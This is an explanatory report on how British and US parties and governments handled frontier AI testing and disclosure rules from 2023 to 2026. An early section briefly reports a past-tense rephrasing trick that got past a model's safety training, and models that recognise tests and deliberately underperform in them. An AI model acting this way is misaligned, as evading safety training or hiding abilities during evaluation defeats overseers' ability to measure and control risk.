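# Political parties and frontier AI rules in democracies: testing and disclosure before and after elections

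## What testing and disclosure rules require, and what counts as a party's position

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, political parties in democracies have disagreed over whether the law should require these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and disclose what they find. Several governments began with voluntary agreements. Some parties then promised binding law at an election, but their conduct in office did not always match the promise. Politicians use the word "testing" for duties that differ widely in cost and effect, so the terms need defining before the parties' positions can be compared.

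*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a model as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the category without changing, because newer models overtake it. Legislators usually want a threshold that a company can check before it starts work, so many laws use the amount of computation instead.

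### What a safety test looks for

A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of what dangerous things a model can do or tends to do, and of whether its safeguards hold. To measure ability, testers set the model tasks in a field such as hacking or biology and score the results. To test safeguards, they use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and look for ways to get a forbidden answer. Sometimes this is easy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, mentions researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

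Several companies have published "if-then" commitments to add security and monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 some added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that risk.

A test that finds no dangerous skills is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that in experiments some perform below their ability when tested, so a dangerous skill can go unnoticed. Tests required by law therefore produce evidence of uneven quality, which is not enough for a politician to promise that models are safe.

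### Why governments depend on developers

Before release, a model exists only on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders cannot buy access, and building a comparable model to study would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer also keeps private much of what it knows about the training data and the problems that arose during training. A government that wants to test a model before release must either ask the developer for access or pass a law requiring it.

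Access also varies in depth. With what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets a tester inspect the model's internal numbers. Outside testers mostly get black-box access, for a few weeks at most and often for days, on terms the developer sets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests more than 20 business days for its most demanding level of access, which includes white-box methods that no external evaluator had yet piloted on a closed commercial model.

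Government testers get better access to models than most testers do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model could do without them. This access depends on agreements with the companies.

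Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) tests models but is not a regulator, and it relies on voluntary access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already released a model, Mythos 5.1, to selected US organisations without giving it to AISI. The White House reversed the request within weeks, according to a newspaper report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's access had depended on the US government as well as on the companies. A British law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, but it could not force an American company to sell there.

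### Testing, disclosure, incident reports and the power to halt a release

"Mandatory testing" can mean any of four duties. A simple duty to test requires the developer to test its own model, so the company designs the tests, runs them and judges the results. Independent testing puts a government body or an outside organisation in charge. Disclosure to government requires the developer to give test results, safety plans or incident reports to officials, who can keep them confidential. Disclosure to the public makes this information available to journalists and opposition parties, but also to competitors and attackers.

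None of these can replace the others. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret, so publication alone cannot establish that a company's claims are true. If only officials see the results, voters cannot use them to judge a minister's assurance that all is well.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority when a model causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. It picks up problems that tests missed, but only after something has gone wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, treats testing before deployment and incident reporting afterwards as separate things that a government may want. A country could sensibly require either without the other.

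When a model tests badly, the developer decides whether to release it unless a government has the power to stop the release. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave US security agencies up to 30 days to review new models, but participation was voluntary and, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains, the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much stricter rule, under which only developers who submit to oversight would be allowed even to train potentially risky frontier systems.

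### The scale of obligation

Six levels are enough to put these positions side by side.

| Level | What the rule requires | Who gains evidence or power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | Nobody outside the company |
| 1 | A voluntary commitment: a promise that no law enforces | Whoever the company agrees to admit |
| 2 | A duty to publish a safety plan | The public, which sees the plan but not necessarily any results |
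| 3 | A duty to give test results or incident reports to government | Officials |
| 4 | Independent testing before release | The outside tester |
| 5 | Government power to stop a release | The government, which can act on what it learns |

Levels 2 and above on the scale describe binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty or another enforcement power. A duty only to test has no level of its own, because nobody outside the company could tell whether it had complied.

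*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August 2026. This framework belongs at level 1. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the Biden administration used that act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to make developers report safety test results to the government. That took the administration to level 3 without passing through level 2.

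Laws also combine levels. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires a published safety framework (level 2) and incident reports to a state office (part of level 3). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but set no particular standard for the published documents. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, did not reach level 4 or 5, although it required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A yearly audit can come months after a release, and the developer would have controlled the shutdown switch.

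A rule's scope and penalties matter as much as its level. A level 3 rule with wide scope and heavy fines may constrain the industry more than a level 4 rule that covers two models and carries small fines. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $20 million under SB 1047 and $1 million under SB 53. SB 53, the enacted law, also reaches few companies because most of its duties apply only above both a revenue threshold and a computing threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

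A government can still have power over AI developers when its formal rules are at a low level. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government had no general system for approving releases when it did this.

### How a compute threshold works, and what it misses

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. For language models a short formula gives a usable estimate:

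training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out a correction. The factor varies with the model's design, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8.

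Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵) but below the one in California's SB 53 (10²⁶). In Europe, its developer would face the extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which include notifying the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In California, the law would not cover the model. Both results would be the same at 5 × 10²⁵ or 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

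A model's design can change its compute count, though. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and developers count only those. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calculates that training the model on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below both thresholds. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold.

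Developers can also estimate computation from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. That share is hard to estimate. In *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models well below the EU threshold, measured values gave about 2.2 times as much computation as a flat assumption of 30% would have. For a model close to a threshold, a twofold difference determines whether the law applies. The company supplies the number, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on it in the three jurisdictions it compared.

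Legislators still have decent reasons to use computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calls it a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with scores on standard tests. A company can also estimate it before building the model. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, advised against using it alone and suggested that it might work best as an inexpensive first filter for deciding which companies to examine more closely.

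That seems right, because a training-computation threshold misses some ways a model can become capable or dangerous. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, which the threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier ability from below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A small, specialised biology model might also be dangerous. If the training computation of leading models doubles about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a fixed threshold that only the largest model crosses on the day of the vote may cover many models before the next election. A party that promises to regulate "the most powerful models" has therefore not told companies most of what they would want to know.

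### What counts as a party's position

Many people speak for a party, and they do not always agree. The evidence for its position, from strongest to weakest, runs as follows:

1. A manifesto or platform. The party as a whole issues it before voters choose. A specific promise in it, one whose fulfilment anyone can check, is a pledge.
2. A bill. Its wording fixes the level, the scope and the penalty. A bill from the government or the party leadership says more about the party than one from a single member.
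3. A recorded vote. It shows how many members support a text, although they may be voting on a large package or under instructions.
4. A minister's decision. It can take effect at once, but it may reflect one department's view, and a successor can undo it.
5. A speech or interview by a leading figure.
6. A remark by one member, which is evidence about that member.

This order shows how firmly each item commits the whole party, but not which item is current. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary in Britain's Labour government, rejected a law requiring independent tests, saying that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported the remarks, which he made on a BBC programme. A television interview ranks low, but it is good evidence of what the government intended that week.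 It cannot change what Labour had earlier put to voters.

A politician's statements and official acts can also conflict. Trump, a Republican, had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements before his AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The announcement is stronger evidence of the administration's position that month than his earlier remarks. Whether it created a binding rule depends on what happens to a company that doesn't report an incident.

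What a broken pledge shows about a party's position depends partly on the constitution. In a parliamentary system where one party holds a majority, as in Britain after most elections, the government controls most of the timetable and can normally pass its bills. If it promised an AI law and none appears, the most likely explanation is that it changed its mind or cared more about something else. In a coalition, which has to bargain, a partner may give up its AI pledge in exchange for a tax cut, and the coalition agreement is then better evidence of the joint programme than either party's manifesto. Research on pledge fulfilment generally finds that single-party governments keep more of their promises than coalitions do.

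Pledges are harder to keep in a presidential system when parties share control. In the United States, a party can win both chambers of Congress and still face a veto, which only two-thirds of each chamber can override. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Members can therefore vote for a strict testing law knowing that it will fail, so they risk little by supporting it. A president can act alone by executive order, but the next president can revoke the order on the first day. State legislatures can also pass their own rules, unless Congress or the president stops them through preemption, a federal law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject.

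## Britain, 2023 to July 2024: Conservative voluntary testing and Labour's promise of a legal duty

In 2023 Britain had a Conservative government under Rishi Sunak, with an election due by January 2025. The government arranged to test frontier models by agreement with their developers, who were free to refuse. Labour, the main opposition party, promised to make the tests a legal requirement.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

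The UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, would apply the principles in their own fields. No new law would require them to, and there would be no new AI regulator. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators later, when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the system worked without it. The duty would not have applied to AI companies.

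The government wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. That approach suits a tool for scoring loan applications, because a financial regulator already covers the field. It suits general-purpose models less well, and ministers admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. They still called specific action on such models "premature". They suggested one possible exception, monitoring the computation used in training, perhaps through legally required reports for models over a certain size. They only consulted on this idea, so developers of frontier models stayed at level 0.

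In October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He also objected that only the developers were testing these models, and said that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he said Britain should not rush to regulate. His government favoured innovation by default, as a matter of principle, he said, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to test models. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this, and Sunak announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute, now AISI.

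A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day, governments including those of the United States and China signed a general declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave developers of unusually powerful systems a strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them, but only encouraged developers to be open about how they measured dangerous abilities.

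On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed on testing. The chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that developers were responsible for designing and running safety tests, and that governments had a growing role in making sure outsiders also tested the models. These external tests should take place before and after release and focus especially on dangers to national security and society. Governments planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

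The participants set no deadline, no penalty and no terms of access to unreleased models, and did not promise to publish results. Their agreement therefore belongs at level 1. They also made each government responsible for external testing of models developed in its own country. Eight of the ten companies were American, so Britain had a weaker claim to test their models than the publicity suggested, although the participants recognised that every government has to protect its citizens from models used on its territory.

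In *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK Government press release that accompanied the statement, Sunak called this a historic agreement to test models before and after release. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same release that voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The parties' dispute was partly about timing, since Sunak did not rule out a law. Lloyd (2023), in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, reported that Sunak acknowledged at the closing press conference that the technology would probably need binding rules, but wanted to move quickly without legislation for now. His government later wrote that it would consider binding measures for developers of the most capable systems in certain circumstances. It had no short-term plans for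 any, according to the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

### Labour's promise, version by version

Labour's first proposal was its strictest. In June 2023 Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary and Labour's spokeswoman on the subject, argued that developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. An arm's-length body could run the scheme, as with medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator Australia's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). The proposal is level 5 because a licensing body can refuse a licence. It would also have applied earlier in a model's development than most level 5 rules, because the government could have stopped a company from building a model as well as from releasing it. But the idea came from one spokeswoman, and Peter Kyle, who took over the technology brief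 that autumn, did not include licensing in the requirements he later announced.

Kyle set out his proposal on 2 November 2023, the day of the Bletchley agreement. A Labour government would "urgently" require companies to report before training models above a certain capability threshold. Companies would also have to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) reports a third duty, tough information security.

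The package as a whole was at about level 3 on the scale, or at level 4 on the most demanding reading. The report before training would give officials a company's plans but no test results, so it falls short of a full level 3 duty. Independent oversight could reach level 4 if an outside body ran the tests before release, but would be closer to level 3 if the overseer only checked the company's own work and reported to officials. The security duty is outside the scale because it concerns how well a company guards its models, not what others learn about them. Kyle did not propose a power to stop a release.

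A company cannot tell before training whether a model will meet a capability threshold, so Labour's reporting duty would in practice have needed a compute threshold. The Conservatives had already suggested compute-based reporting in their white paper. The parties were closer on this duty than Kyle implied when he called Sunak an "inaction man".

In February 2024 Kyle went further on disclosure. He told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, so that companies would "have to release all of the test data" and explain what they were testing for. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that the earlier duties to give notice of new models and to test with independent oversight remained. According to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*, the data would go to government officials. The public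 would instead get AISI's assurance that somebody independent was examining the models. This was Labour's clearest version, firmly at level 3, again with a possible element of level 4. It also went well beyond the Bletchley agreement that it was supposed to make statutory, in which the companies had not promised to hand over all their test data.

Kyle was gentler on 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election, when he spoke to entrepreneurs and investors at London Tech Week. Davies's *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* reported that he promised to put AISI "on a statutory footing" and to require frontier labs to release their safety data. Kyle said Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, but would put its existing standards into law so that new entrants to the market had to meet them too. The reported remarks include neither notice before training nor independent oversight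 of tests. A statutory footing would have made AISI harder to abolish, but would not by itself have given it the right to demand a model. This version stays at level 3 because of the disclosure duty, provided that Kyle still meant disclosure to government, which he did not specify.

Labour published its manifesto the next day. In a sentence quoted by Computer Weekly, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. Kyle had used nearly the same phrase in November 2023, when he spoke of binding regulation of "the small group of companies" developing such models. The manifesto left out the specific duties he had proposed then.

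| Version | Before training | Safety tests | Disclosure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, June 2023 | Licence | Not specified | Not specified | 5 |
| Kyle, November 2023 | Report to government | Independent oversight | Not specified beyond the report | About 3, possibly 4 |
| Kyle, February 2024 | Report to government | Independent oversight | All test data, to government | 3, possibly 4 |
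| Kyle, 12 June 2024 | Not mentioned | AISI in law, powers not specified | Safety data, recipient not specified | Probably 3 |
| Manifesto, 13 June 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Anything from 2 to 5 |

Binding rules begin at level 2, so Labour could keep its manifesto promise either by making each company publish a safety plan or by setting up Powell's licensing system. It could also take its time, because the promise no longer included the word "urgently" and a parliament can last five years. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant. In *Manifesto Review*, a survey of the parties' AI policies, Gent (2024) found it unclear how the regulation would work.

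Labour's reasons for leaving out the detail are harder to establish. General wording would let a new government consult before settling the terms. Labour was also courting the industry. Kyle had spent a week in the United States that February, with meetings planned with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among others, and had talked of giving companies the certainty they needed to invest. Either motive could explain the wording, as could the usual practice of keeping manifestos short.

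Labour's pledge is hard to judge. The manifesto commits the whole party but does not cover testing or disclosure, while the speeches that do cover them carry only Kyle's authority. The fairest approach is to judge Labour on whether it introduced any binding rule for these companies, as its manifesto promised, and Kyle on what he said about test data.

### The arguments for and against a legal duty

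Kyle's main argument was a comparison with social media. In February 2024 he said that legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve" on social media, and that Labour would not repeat the mistake with AI. The comparison was topical because the mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager, had just called for tighter controls on social media for under-16s.

The comparison with social media is a good argument for acting early, but it gives little guidance on what to put in the law. People had experienced the harms of social media in ordinary use and could describe them, whereas in 2024 the gravest dangers of frontier models were still mostly forecasts. Ritchie concedes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 article urging Labour to keep its pledge, that the justification in 2024 "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities". Compulsory disclosure of test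 data would have addressed this problem fairly well, because officials could have used the data to check whether the forecasts were coming true.

Kyle also said in November 2023 that unchecked models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. He argued that Britain was falling behind the European Union and the United States, where President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week. His best argument may have been the one about new entrants, because a voluntary code does not apply to a company that never signed it. In 2023 the ten companies at Bletchley included most of the leading Western developers, but nobody could be sure they still would five years later.

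The Conservatives' most serious reply was Sunak's argument that the government did not yet understand the technology well enough to legislate. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), called this "overly bleak" and said it ignored a large body of research on how AI works and what risks it brings. Sunak's argument was strong against detailed technical standards. The participants at Bletchley described thorough evaluation as a complex technical challenge, and a law that fixed particular tests in 2023 would soon have been out of date. His argument is much weaker against a duty on companies to hand over whatever test results they have, because that duty does not depend on settled science and would have given the government some of the understanding Sunak said it lacked.

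A voluntary system was also quicker. AISI first had to prepare its evaluations for the models due in 2024, and a bill might not have become law by then. Sunak also believed that Britain risked losing its access to the companies' models. He said the companies had trusted Britain with access that no other country had, though they could withdraw it at any time.

Other critics of Labour's plan worried about investment. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at Fladgate, told Computing that Labour's plans seemed "laudable at first blush" but needed much more work to avoid discouraging investment. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, said Labour had no plan for balancing safety and growth. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed Sunak's decision not to rush. A House of Lords committee warned in early 2024 that Britain could miss an AI "goldrush" because the government was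 already concentrating too much on safety.

The direct cost of Labour's proposal would probably have been small, because it covered a few large companies that already ran safety tests and had the results. The more plausible danger was that one of them would release its models in Britain late, or not at all, to avoid giving its data to officials. That risk in 2024 depended on how much data the law would require and how well officials could keep it secret, and Labour had not publicly settled either point.

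### The other manifestos of 2024

The seven manifestos in UCREL's *Wmatrix corpus analysis of UK General Election Manifestos* (2024) came out between 10 and 19 June. Tucker (2024) points out in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* that the parties' 2019 programmes barely mentioned AI. In 2024 most of them covered it, but few proposed anything on frontier models.

The Conservatives promised no law. *Party Manifestos 2024*, a side-by-side comparison by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2024), quotes their commitment to continue investing over £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly to support research into the safe use of AI. Davies noted that the chancellor had announced this money the previous autumn. The party was in effect campaigning on its record, a voluntary system (level 1) in which, as Pinsent Masons (2024) described it, AISI would test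 frontier models before the public could use them.

The Liberal Democrats were the only main party to mention testing in their AI proposals. They wanted Britain to join the Trade and Technology Council, a US-EU forum, and to work with other countries on common standards for "AI risk and impact assessment, testing, monitoring and audit". At home they promised a clear and well-resourced regulatory framework covering all sectors. This framework might have included a duty on frontier developers, but the party did not promise one. The manifesto can't be given a level, because it promised no such duty and its transparency pledge applied to AI in the public sector.

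The Greens wanted a precautionary approach and proposed to align Britain with its European neighbours and with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The European Union had by then agreed its AI Act, so full alignment would have brought binding duties for the largest models. But the Greens did not commit to copying the Act, and their more detailed promises were about discrimination, workers' rights and artists' intellectual property.

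Reform UK promised to protect people's data, limit surveillance and scrap EU regulations still in force in Britain, but did not mention AI. The Scottish National Party (SNP) promised to make AI a priority for research and investment and to use it in public services in an "open, ethical and transparent" way. Tucker counts the SNP among the parties calling for regulation, but the pledges he lists deal with how public bodies use AI. Neither party said what developers must test or disclose.

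Labour was therefore the only one of these parties offering voters a legal duty aimed specifically at frontier developers. Few people can have voted Labour for that reason. Tucker thought AI pledges were unlikely to be a priority for voters, and Labour's landslide on 4 July 2024 is weak evidence of public demand for this one. The landslide gave Labour the votes to pass a bill, and in the King's Speech two weeks later the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

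## Britain, July 2024 to summer 2026: how Labour's bill was delayed in office

A King's Speech sets out the bills that a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the UK government's official text of 17 July 2024, names a bill in brackets after most of the measures that needed one, including those on employment rights, football governance and local buses. It names no bill after the sentence on AI, which directly follows the one on employment rights. The government said it "will legislate" on employment, but that it would only "seek to establish" appropriate legislation on the most powerful AI models.

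Deniston and colleagues wrote that newspapers had led people to expect an AI bill that day, but they found nothing in the speech or its briefing notes about what the new requirements would be. They suggested that the government, less than two weeks old, might not have had time to work out the details. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". The promise in the speech, like the one in the manifesto, covered anything from level 2 to level 5, but it was weaker because the government now said only that it would try to regulate.

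### The first bill and the Trump administration

Ministers had planned to introduce an AI bill quickly, according to The Guardian's *UK Delays Plans to Regulate AI as Ministers Seek Alignment with Trump* (2025). In a later report, The Guardian described a short bill, due within months of the election, that would have covered large language models and required companies to hand them over to AISI for testing. This requirement would be level 4 on the scale if the tests had to come before release.

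In opposition, Peter Kyle, now technology secretary, had said that companies would have to give officials the results of their own tests. The bill would instead have required companies to give AISI the models themselves, and AISI could have run tests that a company had not thought of or had preferred not to run. This would have placed a greater burden on the companies and on AISI, which would have needed enough skilled staff to test every model it received.

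The government never introduced this bill. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for building data centres and spreading the use of AI through business and public services. On 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of an international AI summit in Paris. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

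The name change gave AISI no new powers. Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister that September, explained the change in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that AI increasingly had implications for national security, which ministers wanted the institute to prioritise, and that the new name probably also helped it recruit. He added that the decision predated him and his account was second-hand.

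On 24 February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration. A Labour source told the newspaper that the government was reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. No minister has publicly given either reason. The timing fits, because Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January, which undercut Kyle's 2023 argument that Britain was falling behind America. But the name change and the refusal in Paris only weakly support the source's account, since the government had a separate explanation for each.

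A year later Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally and listed his meetings with ministers from Australia, France and Norway, among others. He did not say whether the wish for good relations with Washington had held up the bill.

### A wider bill, then none

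The second postponement came in June 2025, and this time Kyle spoke on the record. Tech Monitor, summarising a Guardian report that quoted him, said the government now expected to introduce a bill in the next session of Parliament. It would be a broad bill covering copyright as well as safety, instead of the narrow one due within months of the 2024 election. The bill would not be ready for the next King's Speech, which unnamed sources thought might not take place until May 2026, nearly two years after the election.

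Adding copyright to the bill tied the testing duty to a much harder dispute. AI developers train their models on books, music and journalism, often without permission. The government had favoured allowing this unless the owner of a work opted out, with rules on disclosing what developers had used. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly, and in the first half of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add disclosure rules to a separate data bill. Pinsent Masons' *'Workable' AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy 'reset'* reported that Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, later told a Lords committee that the government had been wrong. They had still found no workable way for owners to opt out. In March 2026 the government acknowledged that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry supported its original proposals.

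Ministers delayed a duty to let AISI test models by combining it in one large bill with the harder question of who owns training data. The duty does not depend on the answer to that question. There was a case for combining them, because time in Parliament is scarce and both subjects concerned the same companies.

Kyle acknowledged the danger while the bill was delayed. A 2025 PoliticsHome opinion article urging Labour to pass the law quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". In September 2025 Starmer moved him to the business department, and Kendall and Narayan took over the policy.

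The new ministers defended the voluntary system. In October an MP asked for an assessment of how compulsory testing before release would affect risks to the public. In a written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan pointed to AISI's voluntary work with developers and said AISI had tested more than 30 models. Early in December Kendall "all but" confirmed there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which cited Politico.

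Instead of a bill, Kendall and Narayan offered to regulate AI "at the point of use", as Narayan put it in an April 2026 answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was close to the approach in the Conservatives' 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators and put no general duty on model developers. Labour was more willing than the Conservatives to fill particular gaps by law. For example, it took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to extend rules on illegal content to chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover.

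The government had to look for gaps in AI regulation before it could fill them. At the human rights hearing in February 2026, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs a Commons committee, reminded Narayan that Kendall had promised that committee she would legislate for any gaps. Onwurah asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before release. Narayan could name only one example, the conditions that data law places on automated decisions. He said most regulators checked compliance afterwards.

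### The King's Speech of 2026 and the other parties

The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not mention AI. It includes a cyber security bill and a Regulating for Growth Bill, meant to reduce unnecessary regulation. According to briefing notes quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Regulating for Growth Bill would allow trials of new technologies, including AI, in which the government could modify or suspend existing laws. Labour had promised new rules for AI companies, but these trials were now its main proposal affecting them.

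Whatever Starmer thought of the policy, he was too weak politically to confront the technology industry that month. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) said the prime minister was facing his sternest political test yet.

A week later, Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokeswoman, asked Narayan in the Commons where the AI bill was, according to the official record, Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Narayan did not mention a bill in his reply, but said that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

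Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She said AISI's tests had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her example is a better argument for a power to act than for compulsory testing alone. AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a law that only required xAI to submit Grok for those tests might have changed nothing. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy".

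The Conservatives had no single position. Charlie Dewhirst wanted the minister to rule out binding British companies to a European legal framework that could stifle growth. Oliver Dowden, a former deputy prime minister, asked whether the government would change its cyber security bill now that AI models were so good at finding weaknesses in software.

The differences were wider in the Lords, where the Conservative peer Lord Holmes opened a debate on 4 June. In March 2025 he had reintroduced a private member's bill to set up an AI Authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support. In the debate, recorded in Hansard, he called for a law covering all sectors, based on principles such as transparency and accountability, with a responsible officer for AI in each business. Lord Harper, a minister in the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator and preferred a short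 law requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles. A third Conservative said that more regulation was the last thing a growing industry needed. None of the three proposed requiring frontier developers to submit their models for testing.

The firmest demands came from Labour's own side. Baroness Alexander asked whether ministers would regulate AI during development as well as in use, and require tests of high-risk systems before release. She said the United States had just done so, but participation under Trump's June order was voluntary. Another Labour peer asked why the government had dropped the 2024 commitment. He said he was one of more than 100 parliamentarians supporting a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models.

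Both sides in the debate cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had limited that spring because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. The Conservative opponent of regulation took the case as proof that companies have a commercial reason to put safety first. The Labour peer who asked about the dropped commitment had warned earlier in the debate that a company more interested in profit might not hold such a model back. His argument was stronger, because Anthropic's restraint does not show that other companies would do the same, and a legal duty matters most for companies that would not act responsibly without one.

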